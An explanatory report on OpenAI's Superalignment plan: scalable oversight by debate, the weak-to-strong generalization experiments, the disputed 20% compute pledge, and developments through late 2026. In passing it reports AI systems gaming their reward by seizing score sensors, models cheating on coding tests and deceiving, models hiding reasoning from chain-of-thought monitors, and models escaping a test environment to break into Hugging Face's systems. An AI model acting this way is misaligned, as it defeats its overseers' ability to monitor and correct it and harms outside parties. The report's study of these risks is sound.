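One form of scalable oversight is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which made the more useful points. After the announcement, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked whether researchers had lost interest in debate and similar methods because of the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that even an honest opponent may be unable to find.

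According to Mowshowitz, Leike replied that there had never been good reason to believe that these methods would scale indefinitely. He didn't expect the problem to be a big obstacle to automating alignment research for a while. He guessed that the field had gone quiet because people weren't very interested in more toy experiments and language models could not yet do much beyond writing critiques.

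Paul Christiano, who had worked with Leike on the 2017 RLHF experiments, largely agreed. He thought debate was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but saw little sign yet of a practical problem with modestly superhuman systems. He was more concerned about whether people should judge an AI system's proposed actions or the results of those actions.

When a system writes new code, its supervisors can read the code before anyone runs it, or run it and judge the results. Reading it first is safer, but they may reject the system's best ideas if it can predict effects of the code that they can't. Running it will probably get more useful work out of the system, but the surest way for the system to get a high score may be to take control of the sensors or computers that record the score. The robot hand in 2017 did something like this on a tiny scale when it blocked the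 camera's view. Leike had raised part of this problem in his essay when he asked whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write if you aren't allowed to run it, but he left the question open.

In his replies to Dai, Leike said that some loss of performance from closer supervision would be acceptable in an automated alignment researcher, though supervising every step might take much more human time. He was more hopeful about training AI agents to report every problem they could find in another agent's work. Christiano expected real systems to combine both kinds of judgment, with people adjusting the mixture as they learned what worked and what was risky. He thought AI might do huge amounts of research before there was a serious risk of it taking over.

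Mowshowitz was alarmed by the idea of adjusting the mixture as problems appeared. It works if the problems appear gradually and people survive the early ones. He expected many of the techniques to fail at about the point where AI became clever enough to get round them, when there might be no second try. Leike and Christiano were more hopeful that experiments would give enough warning.

### Evidence from newer models

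In 2022, Leike considered it an advantage that basic language models do not pursue goals of their own. Companies have since used much more reinforcement learning to train language models, which could have removed this advantage. In *Alignment is not solved*, written in January 2026 when he was at Anthropic, Leike acknowledged that it had not been obvious that alignment would hold up. Early signs were worrying, as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were prone to deception. He still thought alignment increasingly looked solvable.

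Another overview from early 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Leike had warned Wiblin in 2023 against simply extrapolating a trend like this, saying that models that understand how people are training them would be "a different ballgame".

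Leike has kept to the plan. In *Alignment is not solved*, he still wanted to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. The plan therefore still depends on AI becoming useful enough for this research while it is safe enough to use.

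## What became of the compute pledge and the four-year goal?

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Its first paper came out in December 2023 and dealt with generalization, the part of the plan meant for work that people cannot check even with AI help.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

People supervising a superintelligence would be overseeing a system more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model to supervise a large one. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers, then had it answer new questions, on which it made many mistakes. They trained the large model on those answers. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

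Burns and colleagues hoped that the large model had already gained the ability to do the task in its original training, and that flawed training from the small model would be enough to bring that ability out. The large model might instead have learned the small model's mistakes.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". In a made-up example, the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% with perfect supervision. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 50% of the gap. If it scores 60%, it has recovered none of the gap.

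The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The results varied a lot by task.

The best results were on 22 sets of language questions, covering ethics, common sense and other subjects. Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. In their detailed results, the median was only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. This rose to nearly 80% when they rewarded the large model during training for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with its supervisor. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

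On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, it recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Burns and colleagues used this task to test the step-by-step idea in OpenAI's plan by having a small model supervise a somewhat larger one, which then supervised a larger one still, for three rounds. This worked better than having the small model supervise the final model directly, especially for the largest models. But in early tests it helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with the third task, so they concluded that it would not be enough by itself to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

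The third task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, as the reward model does in RLHF. Here the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying result, because the task is the closest of the three to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues took their results as evidence that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

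The researchers could improve the third result somewhat. Training the large model on the conversations first, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%. Timing mattered because the large model often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up its supervisor's mistakes. But the researchers called this method "cheating" because they needed the correct answers to find the best moment, and nobody would have those for a task beyond human ability.

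Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. A future model will probably predict people's thinking very well, including their mistakes, so it may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's training text also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, whereas a superhuman model's most important abilities may not appear in any text. The main experiments did not include a strong model that deliberately hides what it knows, although deception was Leike's main worry about the automated researcher.

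*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points to another limit. It derives mathematical bounds on the strong model's errors and concludes that the weak supervisor must be fairly good itself and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If the same is true of human supervisors, they will need to know when their judgments are likely to be wrong.

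The paper was a useful start on one part of the plan. To be convinced that superalignment was solved, Burns and colleagues expected to need more realistic experiments, methods that work across many tasks, and a thorough understanding of when and why those methods work, though they did not claim to know exactly what would be enough.

OpenAI launched a $10 million grants programme alongside the paper, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Under OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and research. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk previewing the paper, Burns (2023) had also mentioned more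 than $2 million in prizes, but that money went into the grants instead.

### How much compute the team received

Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He never returned to work after Altman came back. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left the company within days of each other, and OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

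Days later, Kahn published the Fortune investigation into the pledge, based on about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said the team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that its share never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

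The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the loss of Sutskever cannot explain the shortage.

A more precise figure appeared in April 2026. According to an investigation by The New Yorker, as reported by Tech Brew, the team had received only about 1%–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes the magazine's passage, which attributes the figure to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of the compute, though not all, was on the oldest cluster. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better chips for work that made money,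 a claim OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

The two accounts agree well but may not be fully independent, since some of the same people could have spoken to both publications. Kahn's sources had reasons to stay anonymous besides wanting to criticise OpenAI freely. Some feared for their jobs, and others feared losing their OpenAI shares under the agreements that departing employees had to sign.

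If the accounts are right, OpenAI did not give the team a fifth of its July 2023 compute in the first year. It is also very unlikely that the team got 5%, the yearly share if the pledge were spread evenly over four years. The New Yorker's 1%–2% is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But for 1%–2% of the company's compute to equal 5% of the July 2023 amount, OpenAI would have needed 2.5 to 5 times that amount within ten months.

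The reported share fits the loosest reading of the pledge, under which OpenAI could provide 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024 and has until July 2027 to keep it.

OpenAI was probably not following such a schedule, though. Leike had said in 2023 that the team was not yet ready to use a huge amount of compute, but the team was refused compute it requested, so it was ready to use more than it got. And if Murati did say that the commitment had never been realistic, she was presumably not planning to honour it later. It would also be odd for OpenAI to have such a schedule and never tell the team.

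### How OpenAI restated the pledge

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in May 2024 that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, they put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe, which was a different priority from the Superalignment team's.

There was a case for merging the teams. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem from the start, partly because separation can set researchers against each other. Breaking up the team did not cancel the pledge, because other teams could still use the compute.

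In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. Their wording was looser than the original pledge's, omitting both "secured to date" and any mention of superintelligence.

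Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was keeping its promise. NDTV (2024) reported the reply and a post Altman published on X on 1 August. The table compares their wording with the original.

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | Computing resources "we had secured" | "the computing resources" |
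| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety | Safety efforts |
| Recipient | The new team and "many teams" | Teams across the company | "the entire company" |
| Period | Four years | Several years | Not stated |

Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. He has a good case about who was meant to receive the compute, since in 2023 both the announcement and Leike had allowed for other teams to use it. The Fortune investigation and the New Yorker figure therefore can't settle whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because they cover only what the Superalignment team received.

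The change of purpose is harder to defend. "AI safety" also includes the work on current models that OpenAI had kept separate in 2023. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count tests of the next ChatGPT model, or filters that stop people from misusing it, toward the pledge without devoting any more compute to superintelligence.

Altman's wording about the base could also mislead readers in the opposite direction, by making the pledge sound larger. Kwon's "had secured" still referred to July 2023, although a reader who did not know the original pledge might miss it. Altman left those words out, so his post reads like a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, even though OpenAI had made the pledge easier to keep. In the invented example from earlier, where the total triples every year, a fifth of the 2023 compute is 20 units a year, while a fifth of the fourth year's total is 540.

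In his statement about the pledge, Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had allocated so far, a figure that would have helped settle the matter.

### Where the goal stands in late 2026

As of December 2026, the four-year deadline is seven months away. Under Leike's 2023 schedule, the automated alignment researcher should have been mostly finished by mid-2026.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the company believed it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, by March 2028. The 2023 plan was for a somewhat different automated researcher to help align superintelligence by July 2027, eight months earlier.

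AI already does a lot of research work at OpenAI. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) described how the median researcher had gone from modest use of coding agents at the start of the year to using more than $600 worth a day. These numbers measure effort rather than results, and people still choose the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed them very little high-level planning.

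OpenAI still wants to use automated research for alignment. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, put building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" first among the company's priorities. But OpenAI also expects this researcher to make AI more capable. Pachocki wrote that the company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. In 2023 Leike had answered Mowshowitz's worry about this by saying that his team was not trying to teach AI to do research, but OpenAI as a company is now plainly trying to do so.

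Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Kahn reported that OpenAI had admitted in a separate post that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The 2023 announcement set the test of persuading the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. OpenAI has not met that test so far, since its own chief scientist is not persuaded.

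The unsolved problem is closely related to the one in the team's first paper. Pachocki called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment because smarter models face situations increasingly unlike those in their training. He wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of generalization and was unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thought that until it had one, testing whether alignment methods work was arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

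OpenAI's main way of testing this is getting weaker. Its models work through hard problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, which monitors can read for signs of trouble. OpenAI tries not to train on these steps, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down. Pachocki hoped to repair the method and combine it with monitors that look inside the model, but he expected doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

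Pachocki reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warned that progress on alignment might not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems may become. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

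The proposed agreement partly meets the 2023 calls for OpenAI to promise to stop if it had not solved alignment in time. It ties progress to safeguards instead of a date, which removes the temptation to declare success because a deadline is near. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI has not yet bound itself to any particular limit.

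Much less is known about how much compute OpenAI uses for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. This suggests that its compute for safety increased, but doesn't show by how much.

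That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. This figure is separate from the 20% in the pledge, which was for research rather than for monitoring current projects.

It is unclear whether OpenAI counts this monitoring towards the pledge. The 2024 wording would allow it, and a small amount of monitoring could be enough. In the invented example, OpenAI would have 2,700 units of computing in the fourth year. Monitoring 100 of them would take 20 units, as much as the most generous reading of the 2023 pledge requires for that year.
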